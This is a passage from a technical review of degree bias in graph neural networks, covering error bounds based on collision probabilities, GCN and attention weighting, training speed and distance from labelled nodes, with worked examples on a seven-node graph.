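Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, shows that if a model gives its prediction log-odds of t, the true log-odds are κt, where κ depends on the signal and the noise in the average. Bahi uses this formula to study models moved to a different network, but it also applies to differences in degree. In the example above, κ is d/a, where a is the weight that the classifier gives to the average. Suppose training has set a to 4, which is right for nodes with four neighbours. For an average of 1.0, the classifier then gives log-odds of 4, or 98 per cent confidence. If the node has only one neighbour, the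 true log-odds are 1, so the prediction has a 73 per cent chance of being correct. For nodes with 16 neighbours, the same classifier's confidence is too low.

This makes a large difference to the loss. On nodes with one neighbour, the classifier is right 69 per cent of the time, but its average loss is about 0.93. Always answering 50 per cent would give a lower loss of 0.69. This could explain part of the gap in test loss that Subramonian and colleagues found, although their models also use each node's own features.

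### A bound on the error for a single node

The example assumes normal noise, two classes and neighbours that all share the node's class. Subramonian and colleagues prove a more general result without these assumptions. They treat the graph and the classes as fixed and the features as random, with a separate distribution for each class.

Take a test node i of class c and some other class c′. Let Δ be the model's score for c′ minus its score for c, so that the model prefers the wrong class whenever Δ is positive. If the features were drawn again and again, Δ would vary around some mean. Subramonian and colleagues assume that this mean is negative, so that the model is right about the node on average. A general result of probability theory, Cantelli's inequality, then gives

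P(Δ > 0) ≤ 1/(1 + R), with R = (mean of Δ)² / (variance of Δ).

R is large when the mean is far from zero compared with the spread. The inequality holds for any distribution with that mean and variance, and the price of this generality is a loose bound. In the example above, R equals d/4. The bounds for 1, 4 and 16 neighbours are 80, 50 and 20 per cent, while the true error rates are 31, 16 and 2 per cent. (With more than two classes, there is one bound for each wrong class, and the total error rate is at most their sum.)

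The next step is to find out how R depends on a node's position. For this, Subramonian and colleagues simplify the model by removing the non-linear functions between its layers. In a model with L layers and plain averaging, Δ then becomes a sum over random walks of length 0 to L:

Δ = Σ_l Σ_j p_l(i, j) (x_j · w_l).

Here p_l(i, j) is the probability that a walk of l steps from i ends at j, x_j is the feature vector of j, and w_l is the difference between the model's weights for c′ and for c at walk length l. The l = 0 term uses only the features of i itself, and the l = 1 term uses the average of its neighbours' features.

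The mean of the term for length l is the **prediction homogeneity**,

β_l(i) = Σ_j p_l(i, j) E[x_j · w_l].

It is strongly negative if the model rates the nodes where the walks end as likely members of class c, which it usually does when they belong to c.

The variance of the term depends on how evenly the walks spread out. When independent quantities are averaged with unequal weights, the variance of the result contains the squares of the weights. Here the weights are the probabilities p_l(i, j), and the sum of their squares is the **collision probability**,

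α_l(i) = Σ_j p_l(i, j)².

Two independent random walks from i both end at j with probability p_l(i, j)², so summing over j gives α_l(i), the probability that they end at the same node. After one step, each of i's d neighbours has probability 1/d, so α_1(i) = d · (1/d)² = 1/d, the same factor by which averaging reduced the noise variance in the example.

Let M be an upper limit on the variance of x_j · w_l for all nodes and lengths. The variance of each term is then at most Mα_l(i). The terms can share nodes, so their noise may add up, but the variance of the whole sum is never more than L + 1 times the sum of the separate variances. Together, these steps give

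R ≥ (Σ_l β_l(i))² / ( M (L + 1) Σ_l α_l(i) ).

Training can change the homogeneity and M, but not the collision probabilities, which depend only on the graph. If two nodes have the same homogeneity, the bound on the error rate is smaller for the one with lower collision probabilities.

For one layer, the collision probabilities for a node of degree d add up to 1 + 1/d. If the squared sum of the homogeneities is 16 and M is 1, then R is at least 8/(1 + 1/d). At degree 1, R is at least 4 and the bound on the error rate is 0.20. At degree 10, the bound is 0.12. With unlimited neighbours it would still be 0.11, because the noise in the node's own features remains.

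### Upper bounds and actual error rates

Subramonian and colleagues prove that high-degree nodes tend to have a lower upper bound on their probability of misclassification, though they describe the result as a proof that the probability itself tends to be lower. Upper bounds of 20 per cent for a low-degree node and 12 per cent for a high-degree node would still allow error rates of 5 and 10 per cent respectively. Ruling this out would also require a lower bound on the error rate, and they note that such a bound needs further assumptions about the distribution of the scores.

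Normally distributed features are enough in the one-layer case. The node's own features and those of its neighbours are independent, so the variance of Δ is 1 + 1/d if every node contributes a variance of 1. The factor L + 1 drops out, and R equals 16/(1 + 1/d). The error rate is then 0.23 per cent at degree 1 and 0.007 per cent at degree 10. The low-degree node does worse, as the bounds suggest, but the difference is about a fifth of a percentage point, compared with 8 points between the bounds. The theorem is therefore reasonably good at identifying which nodes are at a disadvantage but poor at estimating how much accuracy they lose.

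### Nodes with the same degree can differ

With two layers, the collision probabilities also depend on the neighbours' links. The table below lists them for the seven-node graph of hub A, spokes B, C and D, and tail E, F and G. The last column again assumes a squared homogeneity of 16 and an M of 1.

| Node | Degree | One step | Two steps | Sum, including 1 for the node itself | Bound on error rate |
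|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 2.03 | 0.28 |
| B, C, D | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.30 |
| E | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| F | 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 2.13 | 0.28 |
| G | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.32 |

B and G have one link each, so a walk from B must step first to A, and a walk from G must step first to F. The walk can then continue to any of four nodes from A but only two from F, so B has the lower sum. Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a different analysis, in which a further layer removes noise to the extent that it brings in nodes that earlier layers had not reached. The second layer brings in three such nodes for B and one for G.

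The hub, A, has the most links but not the lowest sum. Three of its neighbours link only to A, so seven out of eight two-step walks from A return to it and only count its own features again. E has half as many links but a more varied neighbourhood.

Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that collision probabilities fall with degree. They can write the sum as 1 plus a term divided by d², but that term also grows with d, and it can grow a lot for a hub like A. They also point out that the end point of a very long walk hardly depends on where the walk started, so long walks add about the same amount for every node, and most of the difference between nodes comes from the first few steps.

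### Residual connections and self-loops

A residual connection passes a node's own features, or its earlier representation, to a later layer without averaging. In the bound, this produces the term for walks of length 0, which is 1 for every node. Without that term, the inverse of the summed collision probability in a one-layer model would be d, so a node with ten neighbours would have ten times the value of a node with one. The term changes the values to 0.91 for the node with ten neighbours and 0.50 for the node with one, a ratio of 1.8. As Subramonian and colleagues say, residual connections make nodes of different degrees more alike.

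They also say that self-loops, which include the node in its own average, have the opposite effect. They give no proof, and the claim is wrong for one layer. A self-loop changes the one-step collision probability from 1/d to 1/(d + 1), and the ratio between degree 10 and degree 1 falls from 1.8 to 1.4.

With two layers, the effect of self-loops varies from node to node. On the seven-node graph, they make the averages for all three nodes less noisy, reducing the sum from 2.03 to 1.44 for A, from 2.25 to 1.78 for B and from 2.50 to 1.88 for G. The hub, A, has the largest relative reduction because its walks return to A less often, so the ratio between G and A rises from 1.23 to 1.30. But the ratio between G and B falls from 1.11 to 1.06. Whether self-loops widen the gap depends on the number of layers and on which nodes one compares.

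### Measurements on real networks

The theorem applies to a simplified model, so Subramonian and colleagues checked its implications on ordinary three-layer networks, which keep the non-linear functions. They compared the 100 nodes with the fewest links and the 100 with the most. With plain averaging on CiteSeer, the two groups' representations had similar centres, but those of the low-degree nodes were more spread out. As a result, low-degree nodes of one class were more often close to nodes of another. Low-degree nodes also had the larger variance on most of the other graphs where neighbours tend to share a class.

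The theory predicts this pattern, in which the groups differ mainly in their spread. If low-degree nodes did worse because their neighbours had misleading features on average, the centres should have differed. The low-degree nodes in CiteSeer also come mostly from a few classes, which, if anything, should have made them less spread out.

The measured spread isn't quite the variance in the theorem, however. The theorem concerns one node whose features are drawn repeatedly, while the measurement compares 100 different nodes. These nodes also differ in the classes of their neighbours, and such differences are larger among low-degree nodes. A node with a single neighbour has either no neighbours of its own class or nothing else. Bahi's formula for the variance of a neighbour average includes both sources:

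(4h(1 − h)r² + s²)/d.

Suppose a neighbour shares the node's class with probability h, the class averages are +r and −r, and the feature noise has variance s². If h is 0.8 and r equals s, differences in the neighbours' classes account for 39 per cent of the variance in the average of the neighbours' features, and feature noise accounts for the rest. Both parts shrink as the number of neighbours grows, so the average still varies more for a node with few neighbours.

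Subramonian and colleagues also plotted the inverse of the summed collision probability against degree and found a strong positive association for all three ways of weighting neighbours. Some association was inevitable, since the one-step collision probability under plain averaging is 1/d by definition. The plots show that longer walks don't cancel this association in real networks, though they could in a network full of hubs like A.

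From this association and the lower test loss of high-degree nodes, they conclude that varied neighbourhoods go with lower loss, but this doesn't necessarily follow. If degree had a correlation of 0.8 with inverse collision probability and −0.3 with loss, the correlation between inverse collision probability and loss could be anything from −0.81 to +0.33. A direct test of whether collision probability matters beyond degree would compare the loss of nodes like B and G, which differ only in collision probability.

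### When neighbours share their noise

Averaging works best if the neighbours' deviations from the class average are independent. In real networks they may not be. Two papers that cite the same paper on query optimisation probably share more vocabulary than two random papers on databases. If the noise of any two neighbours has a correlation of ρ, and each has a variance of 1, the variance of their average is

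ρ + (1 − ρ)/d.

This never falls below ρ, however many neighbours a node has. With a correlation of 0.1, the error rates in the example for 1, 4 and 16 neighbours are 31, 19 and 10 per cent, instead of 31, 16 and 2. With unlimited neighbours, the error rate would still be 6 per cent. Shared noise therefore reduces the advantage of well-connected nodes but does not remove it.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution*, measured how similar neighbours are beyond what their classes explain. They subtracted the class average from each node's features and compared the node's distance to its neighbours with its distance to all other nodes. Their score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means neighbours are no more alike than random nodes. Across 24 datasets, the score averaged 0.06 in absolute value. It was positive in 16 of them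 and below 0.13 in all but one. A score of 0.06 means neighbours are 6 per cent closer than random nodes, which for data with many features corresponds very roughly to a correlation of 0.12. The independence assumption is therefore slightly wrong for most networks, but even a correlation this small can matter for nodes with many neighbours.

An experiment in the same paper shows that the similarity between neighbours' features matters in practice. Lee and colleagues shuffled the features at random among nodes of the same class, which breaks this similarity but keeps the links and the class information in the features. The accuracy of a GCN rose consistently as they shuffled more nodes. Accuracy stayed the same for label propagation, which ignores features, and for a neural network that doesn't use links. If shared noise is the reason, the shuffle should have helped high-degree nodes most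 and widened the accuracy gap between them and low-degree nodes. Breaking down the accuracies by degree would show whether it did.

### Changing how evenly links are spread

Much of the theory on neighbour averaging uses a random-graph model in which every pair of nodes in the same class has the same chance of a link. *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2021) proves that, in such a model, averaging lets a straight boundary separate classes that are closer together by a factor of roughly √D, where D is the expected degree. With 16 links per node, about a quarter of the distance would be enough. Subramonian and colleagues object that in a large network of this kind, all nodes of a class have nearly the same degree. The model can therefore explain why a denser network is easier to classify, but it is a poor model of differences between nodes in the same network.

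Li, Mei and Ma (2023), in *A Metadata-Driven Approach to Understand Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by giving each node its own tendency to form links. They prove that, after averaging, a straight boundary very probably separates all nodes above some threshold of expected degree. The threshold can be lower if the classes are further apart. The theorem does not establish whether nodes below the threshold are separable.

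Their result suggests that a network with very unequal degrees should be harder to classify than one with the same number of links spread evenly. The same is true in the first example. If every node has 16 neighbours, the error rate is 2.3 per cent. If half the nodes have one neighbour and the other half have 31, the average degree is still 16, but the error rate is 15.6 per cent, because the nodes that lose links lose far more accuracy than the others gain.

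Li and colleagues tested this on five artificial networks, each with 5,000 nodes and an average degree of 30. They varied the Gini coefficient of the degrees, which is 0 if all nodes have the same number of links and close to 1 if a few nodes have almost all of them. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Gini coefficient | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | Network without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 94.8 | 87.8 | 74.6 | 70.5 |
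| 0.354 | 90.6 | 85.7 | 73.7 | 66.0 |
| 0.526 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 74.2 | 65.5 |
| 0.761 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| 0.906 | 79.8 | 76.0 | 65.9 | 59.5 |

GCN and GraphSAGE got steadily worse as the degrees became more unequal, while GAT changed little until the last network. A network without links should have had about the same accuracy every time, but its accuracy varied by 16 points. The features evidently weren't equally informative in all five networks, and seem to have been least informative in the one with the most unequal degrees. Li and colleagues nonetheless take the lack of a clear trend in the last column as a sign that they controlled the experiment reasonably well.

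The networks with coefficients of 0.075 and 0.761 make a better comparison. The model that doesn't use links was 5 points more accurate on the second network, so that network's features were probably no harder to classify. But GCN was 13 points less accurate on it, and GraphSAGE was 6 points less accurate. This is good evidence that the distribution of links itself affects accuracy, although accuracies for whole networks can't show how many of the additional errors were on low-degree nodes.

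## What the weighting of neighbours in GCN and GAT does to low-degree nodes

In a GCN, the neighbour weights add up to more for well-connected nodes than for low-degree ones, unlike in plain averaging, so well-connected nodes get larger representations. Several papers attribute degree bias to this difference in size or to its effects in training. The difference has little direct effect on which class a GCN predicts, but it changes how confident the model is and how fast it learns.

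### Representations that grow with the square root of degree

The weight that a GCN gives to neighbour j in the update of node i splits into three factors:

1/√(d_i d_j) = √d_i · (1/d_i) · (1/√d_j).

A GCN layer divides each neighbour's features by the square root of that neighbour's degree, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the square root of the node's own degree.

Suppose every neighbour has degree 4, and its features consist of a class signal μ and independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. Leaving self-links aside, these are the results for nodes with 4 and 16 neighbours:

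| Filter | Degree | Weight per neighbour | Class signal | Noise | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 4 | 1/4 | μ | σ/2 | 2μ/σ |
| Averaging | 16 | 1/16 | μ | σ/4 | 4μ/σ |
| GCN | 4 | 1/4 | μ | σ/2 | 2μ/σ |
| GCN | 16 | 1/8 | 2μ | σ/2 | 4μ/σ |

For the node with 16 neighbours, averaging keeps the signal at μ and halves the noise, while the GCN doubles the signal and leaves the noise unchanged. Both give the same signal-to-noise ratio, so a classifier that only checks whether a node's value is positive or negative makes the same errors with either filter.

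On CiteSeer, GCN weights scattered high-degree nodes more widely but gave low-degree nodes the higher loss. These results are consistent because scatter only leads to errors if it is large compared with the distance to the boundary between classes. Subramonian and colleagues found that low-degree nodes lay closer to that boundary under GCN weights.

Adding layers does not compound the effect, because multiplying by √d at the end of one layer cancels dividing by √d at the start of the next. Only the first division and the last multiplication remain.

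The square-root rule is only approximate, because the neighbours' degrees matter too. In the seven-node graph of hub A, spokes B, C and D, and tail E, F and G, the GCN weights (with self-links) add up to 1.41 for A, 1.08 for F, 0.93 for E, 0.91 for G and 0.82 for B. B and G have one link each, but B's total is lower because its only neighbour is the hub, and a GCN gives little weight to hubs.

### What the smaller scale changes at prediction time

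The cancellation between layers still holds with the non-linear function ReLU, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A GCN as Kipf and Welling defined it, without added constants, therefore predicts exactly the same classes as an averaging network with the same weight matrices whose input features have been divided by the square root of each node's degree. The only other difference is that the GCN finally multiplies all of node i's class scores by √d_i, which does not change which score is highest, so a small representation cannot turn a correct prediction into a wrong one in such a network.

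GCN's weighting lowers the model's confidence, which can be an improvement for low-degree nodes. Take the earlier example with two classes, one weak feature and a classifier tuned to nodes with four neighbours. If a node's only neighbour has a feature value of 1.0, plain averaging gives 98 per cent confidence, when the correct figure is 73 per cent. GCN weights reduce this to 88 per cent if all neighbours have degree 4. Over all nodes with one neighbour, they reduce the average loss from 0.93 to 0.64, where the best possible value is 0.58. Accuracy is 69 per cent in every case. The low magnitude of these nodes' representations is therefore closer to a partial correction for having little evidence in this example, although Subramonian and colleagues count it as a disadvantage.

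The scale can affect the predicted class if the model adds a term that doesn't shrink with the neighbours' contribution. One example is a constant that favours a common class, which would move more low-degree nodes into that class. Another is the node's own features, which enter separately in the models that Subramonian and colleagues analysed.

Their Theorem 3 covers this case. It has the same form as their result for averaging, which bounds a node's error rate by 1/(1 + R), but now

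R ≥ (Σ_l β̃_l(i))² / ( M (L + 1) Σ_l α̃_l(i) ),

with

β̃_l(i) = Σ_j p_l(i, j) E[x_j · w_l] / √d_j and α̃_l(i) = Σ_j p_l(i, j)² / d_j.

The symbols p_l, w_l, L and M are defined as before. The β̃ and α̃ terms are the prediction homogeneity and the collision probability, but with less weight on well-connected nodes at the end of a walk. Node i's own factor of √d_i appears in the mean of the score difference, and its square appears in the variance, so it cancels from R.

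The degree of i still enters through its own features, which the walk of length 0 divides by √d_i. Suppose a one-layer model has M = 1, every neighbour has degree 4, and under averaging the node's own features and its neighbours' features each contribute −2 to the mean. The bounds on the error rate are then:

| Degree | Averaging | GCN weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
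| 16 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The gap is wider under GCN weights, mostly because the node with 16 neighbours does better. Those neighbours are much stronger evidence than the node's own features, and a GCN gives them more weight than averaging does. At degree 1, the GCN gives the single neighbour slightly too little weight. These are upper bounds for fixed weight matrices, and training would produce different matrices for the two filters.

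Many networks also rescale each node's representation, which removes the difference in size. In *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm*, Tomar and Das (2026) examined LayerNorm, a common method that subtracts the mean of a node's representation and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling a representation also doubles its standard deviation, so the output stays the same except for the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They tested this with attention networks that select nodes, such as the people from whom a message would spread furthest. Multiplying each representation by a degree-based factor before LayerNorm changed the results by at most 0.6 per cent, while applying the same factor after LayerNorm improved them by 0.5 to 9.7 per cent. GraphSAGE's rescaling to length one should have the same effect as LayerNorm. However, Tomar and Das point out that a factor that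 disappears from the prediction can still change the size of the training steps.

### High-degree nodes can learn faster

A training step changes the weight matrices, and a node's scores change by its aggregated features multiplied by the change in the matrices. If those features are twice as large, the same step changes the scores by twice as much.

Theorem 4 of Subramonian and colleagues turns this into a limit on how much the loss of node i can change in one step of a GCN without non-linear layers:

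|change in loss of i| ≤ √d_i · √2 · η · ‖ε‖ · Σ_l ‖χ̃_l(i)‖.

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ‖ε‖ is the total prediction error on the labelled nodes used in the step. The last factor measures how similar the features around i are to those around the labelled nodes, again giving less weight to well-connected nodes. All else being equal, the limit for a node with 16 links is twice the limit for a node with four. For plain averaging, Theorem 5 in the same paper gives the same limit without √d_i.

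The theorem doesn't prove that low-degree nodes learn more slowly, because the actual change in loss can be far below the limit. The limit also applies to increases in loss, so a bad training step can raise a well-connected node's loss more than a low-degree node's. The similarity factor also varies between nodes. A low-degree node usually has a smaller neighbourhood, which tends to overlap less with the neighbourhoods of labelled nodes, and this can slow its learning under either filter.

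Subramonian and colleagues compared the theorem with the loss curves of their non-linear networks. On CiteSeer, the curves for the 100 highest-degree and 100 lowest-degree nodes overlapped for about the first 20 epochs under both averaging and attention, with each epoch a single training step on all labelled nodes. Under GCN weights, the loss of high-degree nodes fell faster from the start on both CiteSeer and the other networks. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, but the underlying argument applies to any change in the weights.

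The contrast with averaging is less clear on the other networks. Subramonian and colleagues report that under averaging, too, the loss of high-degree nodes generally fell faster than that of low-degree nodes, except on the two Wikipedia networks. They also report that the loss of low-degree nodes fell more slowly under averaging than under GCN weights. If so, a GCN widens the difference in learning speed by speeding up learning on high-degree nodes, without slowing it on low-degree nodes.

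### Influence and unequal gradients

Tang and colleagues had already found a square root of degree in 2020, by a different route. They define the influence between nodes i and k as

I(i, k) = ‖E[∂x_i^L / ∂x_k]‖,

which measures how much the final representation of i responds to a small change in the input features of k. The influence score S(i) is the sum of I(i, k) over all labelled nodes k. According to Tang and colleagues, if i has a higher degree than j, then S(i) is greater than S(j) in an untrained GCN with ReLU.

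The proof follows the paths from i to k. The last layer adds up the contributions of node i's d_i neighbours and multiplies the sum by 1/√d_i. Tang and colleagues assume that the neighbourhoods are close to random, so every neighbour contributes the same amount on average. The total is then proportional to d_i/√d_i = √d_i.

Without that assumption, the theorem can fail. Suppose spoke C is the only labelled node in the seven-node graph. B is two links from C, so in a two-layer GCN C's features reach it, with a combined filter weight of 0.1. F has twice as many links as B, but it is three links from C, so C's features do not reach it. Tang and colleagues also found that influence increased with degree on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Reddit, so the assumption may be good enough for averages over many nodes.

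They conclude that high-degree nodes have more impact on training and that this makes error rates unequal. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't follow from the theorem. A node that responds twice as strongly to its surroundings also responds twice as strongly to misleading features, as the table for 4 and 16 neighbours shows. The theorem is also about features rather than labels, and about an untrained network. Under plain averaging, the same argument gives d_i · (1/d_i) = 1, so the response doesn't depend on degree, yet averaging networks also have degree bias.

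Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *RawlsGCN*, look at the gradient instead, which tells the training procedure how to change each weight matrix. They show that the gradient for a GCN layer is a weighted sum over nodes,

∂J/∂W = Σ_i s_i I_i,

where J is the loss, s_i is the sum of the filter weights for node i, and the matrix I_i combines the average representation of its neighbours with the derivative of the loss with respect to i's output. In the seven-node graph, s_i is 1.41 for the hub and 0.82 for B. In real networks it also tends to increase with degree, and Kang and colleagues call this the root cause of the bias. On Amazon Photo, with 20 labelled products per category, a straight line through their GCN results has accuracy rising by about 0.34 percentage points per link, or 17 points over 50 links.

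But a node's contribution to the gradient depends on its current error, which is part of I_i, as well as on s_i. In the last layer, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's score is the predicted probability minus one. If the model gives the hub's true class a probability of 0.95 and B's a probability of 0.6, their contributions are proportional to 1.41 × 0.05 = 0.07 and 0.82 × 0.4 = 0.33, ignoring differences in the neighbours' features. A low-degree node that the model hasn't yet learned to classify can therefore contribute more than a hub that it already classifies well. Low-degree nodes are also far more numerous in most networks, so together they may contribute most of the gradient even if each one contributes less than a hub.

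Unequal sums cannot be the root cause of the bias in averaging networks, where s_i is one for every node, but they may well add to it in a GCN. When Kang and colleagues equalised the sums in the gradient and left the filter unchanged, the differences in loss between degree groups shrank on all six of their graphs but did not disappear.

An independent analysis supports the idea that the effect of GCN weights on training depends on both degrees. Sabanayagam, Esser and Ghoshdastidar (2022), in *Analysis of Convolutions, Non-linearity and Depth in Graph Neural Networks*, studied infinitely wide networks, for which they could calculate how strongly a training step on node j changes the prediction for node i. For two classes and a network with two linear layers, the effect under GCN weights is proportional to

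(1 ± r⁴) √(π_i π_j), with r = (p − q)/(p + q).

The sign is plus if the nodes share a class and minus if they don't. π_i is proportional to the expected degree of i, and p and q set how common links are within and between classes. If links within a class are four times as common as links between classes, r is 0.6, and a labelled node affects nodes of its own class 1.3 times as much as nodes of the other class. A labelled node with 16 times the degree has four times the effect, so early in training a hub of the wrong class can affect a node about three times as much as a low-degree node of the right class. The factor √(π_i π_j) does not appear under averaging.

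Sabanayagam and colleagues conclude that averaging preserves the classes better than GCN weights do, and on Cora it generally gave higher accuracy across different numbers of layers. They make an exception for networks without communities, in which a densely linked core is surrounded by a sparse periphery. In these networks, averaging gives every pair of nodes the same value, while GCN weights retain information about degree, which would help if the task were to tell core from periphery.

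Their formula replaces the actual links with expected values, which removes the noise that comes from having few neighbours. The theory therefore isolates the effect of the weights. This is also why averaging treats nodes of all degrees alike in their theory but not in experiments.

### Training accuracy gets close to 100 per cent

A different explanation is that these networks cannot tell some nodes apart. Plain averaging, for example, discards the number of neighbours. One of the 38 papers that Subramonian and colleagues reviewed attributes degree bias to this kind of failure.

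They tested it with the Weisfeiler–Leman procedure, which assigns each node a colour based on its features and then repeatedly refines the colours using those of its neighbours. If two nodes still have the same colour at the end, no standard message-passing model can distinguish them. Training accuracy is therefore highest when the model predicts the most common class for each colour. This maximum was often close to 100 per cent on the eight networks, and with enough training, models using averaging, GCN weights or attention all reached it.

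So the GNNs can distinguish the labelled nodes well enough to classify them, including those with few links. This is strong evidence against limited expressive power as a cause of degree bias on these graphs, where each node has hundreds or thousands of features and few nodes start out identical. On graphs with few or no node features, the highest accuracy the GNNs can reach could be much lower.

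The result also limits what learning speed can explain. If a model eventually classifies nearly all labelled nodes correctly, it has learned to classify the low-degree ones too, and a remaining gap on test nodes must have other causes. Learning speed matters more if training stops early, for example because each epoch takes a lot of computation on a large network. It may also have affected the test results of Subramonian and colleagues, who trained each model up to the ceiling but then used the version with the highest accuracy on the 500 tuning nodes, which could come from an earlier epoch.

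### Attention

In a GAT, the weights for each node's neighbours add up to one, as in plain averaging, so the node's representation should not grow with degree. Subramonian and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that their results for averaging may carry over to attention if low-degree nodes generally receive less attention. The proof for averaging relies on weights that depend only on the graph, whereas attention weights also depend on the features, so a neighbour may get more weight because noise has made its features unusual.

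Unequal attention also reduces the benefit of having many neighbours. With fixed weights and independent noise, the variance of the average is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when all weights are equal. Suppose a node has 16 neighbours, and one receives half the attention weight while the others share the rest equally. The sum of squares is then 0.27, and the average is about as noisy as a plain average over four neighbours. Such attention would narrow the gap by making predictions for well-connected nodes worse.

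Attention can filter out misleading neighbours, which helps most when a node has others to average over. If four of a node's 16 neighbours belong to another class, GAT can filter out those four and still average over the other 12.

Bismuth (2026) proves in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* that if nodes attend only to themselves and their neighbours, a node of degree d in a graph of n nodes can receive at most (d + 1)/n of all attention. In the seven-node graph, the limit is 5/7 for A and 2/7 for B. This limit fits the condition that Subramonian and colleagues attach to their suggestion but does not guarantee that the condition holds, because a well-connected node may receive much less than its maximum. The limit also restricts B's effect on other nodes rather than the accuracy of the prediction for B.

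Graph transformers avoid this limit by letting nodes attend to nodes they are not linked to. Bismuth studied these models on molecules and found that in half or more of the attention mechanisms, at least one atom directed over 90 per cent of its attention beyond its direct neighbours. The concentration of attention depended mainly on the formula for scoring pairs of atoms. Changing the formula in the same model raised the share of mechanisms that focused on the same atom from 9 to 68 per cent. The models predicted properties of whole molecules, so the experiments did not measure accuracy by node degree.

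Access to distant nodes doesn't seem enough to remove degree bias. In *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation*, Hoang, Jeon and Lee (2025) plotted a graph transformer's errors on the Amazon Photo and Amazon Computers networks and found that it misclassified low-degree products more often. They infer that these products lack information from relevant nodes, and that attending to more nodes does not make up for it. As with the computer products in the GRL-Safety benchmark, harder categories could also explain the errors.

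## Distance from the labelled nodes

A node with many links is more likely to be near a labelled node, and training sets the weight matrices using only the labelled nodes. Most of the causes so far don't depend on which nodes are labelled. The error bound based on prediction homogeneity, for example, takes the trained weight matrices as given.

### The chance of a labelled neighbour

Suppose a share p of all nodes, picked at random, have labels. A node with d neighbours then has at least one labelled neighbour with probability

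1 − (1 − p)^d.

| Share of nodes with labels | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 40.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 59% | 89.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 97.4% | 99.99% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

When 5 per cent of nodes are labelled, about the share in Kipf and Welling's experiment on Cora, a node of degree 10 is eight times as likely to have a labelled neighbour as a node of degree 1. The difference in percentage points is largest when about 23 per cent of nodes are labelled. It shrinks when labels are so rare that hardly any node has a labelled neighbour, or so common that almost every node does.

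Tang and colleagues measured the share of nodes with a labelled neighbour on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Reddit, using the standard training sets, and found that high-degree nodes were much more likely to have one. They argue that nodes with a labelled neighbour take part in training more often, and that GCNs therefore classify high-degree nodes better.

The measurement is unsurprising, since the formula predicts it for any random choice of labels. It does not establish that a labelled neighbour improves accuracy, and the results on PubMed give reason for doubt. PubMed's standard training set has labels for 60 of 19,717 papers, or 0.3 per cent, so only about 3 per cent of papers with ten links would have a labelled neighbour. The error rate still fell as degree rose. Labelled papers two links away could explain more of this fall. If 100 papers lie within two links of a paper, the chance that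 at least one has a label is 26 per cent.

A GCN doesn't pass labels along the links, so a neighbour's label can only help through the weight matrices. Matrices that suit a labelled node also tend to suit nodes with similar combined features, which nodes with overlapping neighbourhoods often have.

In the seven-node graph of hub A, spokes B, C and D, and tail E, F and G, suppose that only C has a label. With two layers of plain averaging, B and C both draw on A, B, C, D and E, and the weights in their averages overlap by 75 per cent. G and C share only E, and their weights overlap by 10 per cent. Weight matrices that work for C will therefore probably work for B if the two share a class, but they are largely untested for G.

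### Accuracy by distance from the training set

Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let z_i be the combined features of node i after message passing. For a group m of test nodes, they define the distance to the training set as

ε_m = max_j min_i ‖z_i − z_j‖,

where j runs over the group and i over the labelled nodes. In words, they find the nearest labelled node for each test node and take the largest of these distances. With high probability,

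error on group m ≤ margin error on labelled nodes + O( cKε_m + … ).

The margin error is the share of labelled nodes that the model gets wrong or only narrowly right. K is the number of classes, and c limits how fast the probability of a class can change with the combined features. If two nodes are a distance ε apart, the probability of each class differs by at most cε, so the differences add up to at most cKε over all classes. The omitted terms shrink as the number of labelled nodes grows.

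Like the earlier bounds, this one is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that distant groups do worse. It also requires message passing and the learned layers to be separate steps, which rules out GCN and GAT, where every layer does both. Ma and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on GCN and GAT as well as on two models that fit the theory, SGC and APPNP. SGC is a GCN without the non-linear functions between layers. APPNP first predicts a class from each node's own features and then spreads the predictions over the graph.

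They labelled 20 random nodes per class, tested on 1,000 others and repeated this 40 times. Each time, they sorted the test nodes into five equal groups by distance from the nearest labelled node. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, accuracy fell from the nearest group to the farthest for all four models, except APPNP on Cora. The trend was similar when they measured distance by the number of links on the shortest path.

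But accuracy also fell with distance for a neural network that ignores the links. Linked papers tend to use similar words, so a paper near a labelled one is easier to classify from its text alone. To remove this effect, Ma and colleagues added random noise to the features, with five times their overall magnitude. The trend then disappeared for the network without links on Cora and PubMed and became weaker on Citeseer, but it remained for all four graph neural networks. Message passing therefore contributes to the trend, although some of the original trend was due to similar text.

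When Ma and colleagues sorted the same test nodes by degree into five equal groups, they found no clear trend for most combinations of model and network. This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that errors fell steeply over the first few links on the same three networks. The way the nodes were grouped may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues tested a GAT on PubMed and obtained F1 scores, a measure similar to accuracy, of 84 per cent for papers with one link, 88 for two and 94 for three, with no consistent trend after that. Their test set had 483 papers with one link and 349 with two to seven. If about half of all test papers have a single link, two of the five groups contain only those papers, and accuracy should be the same in both.

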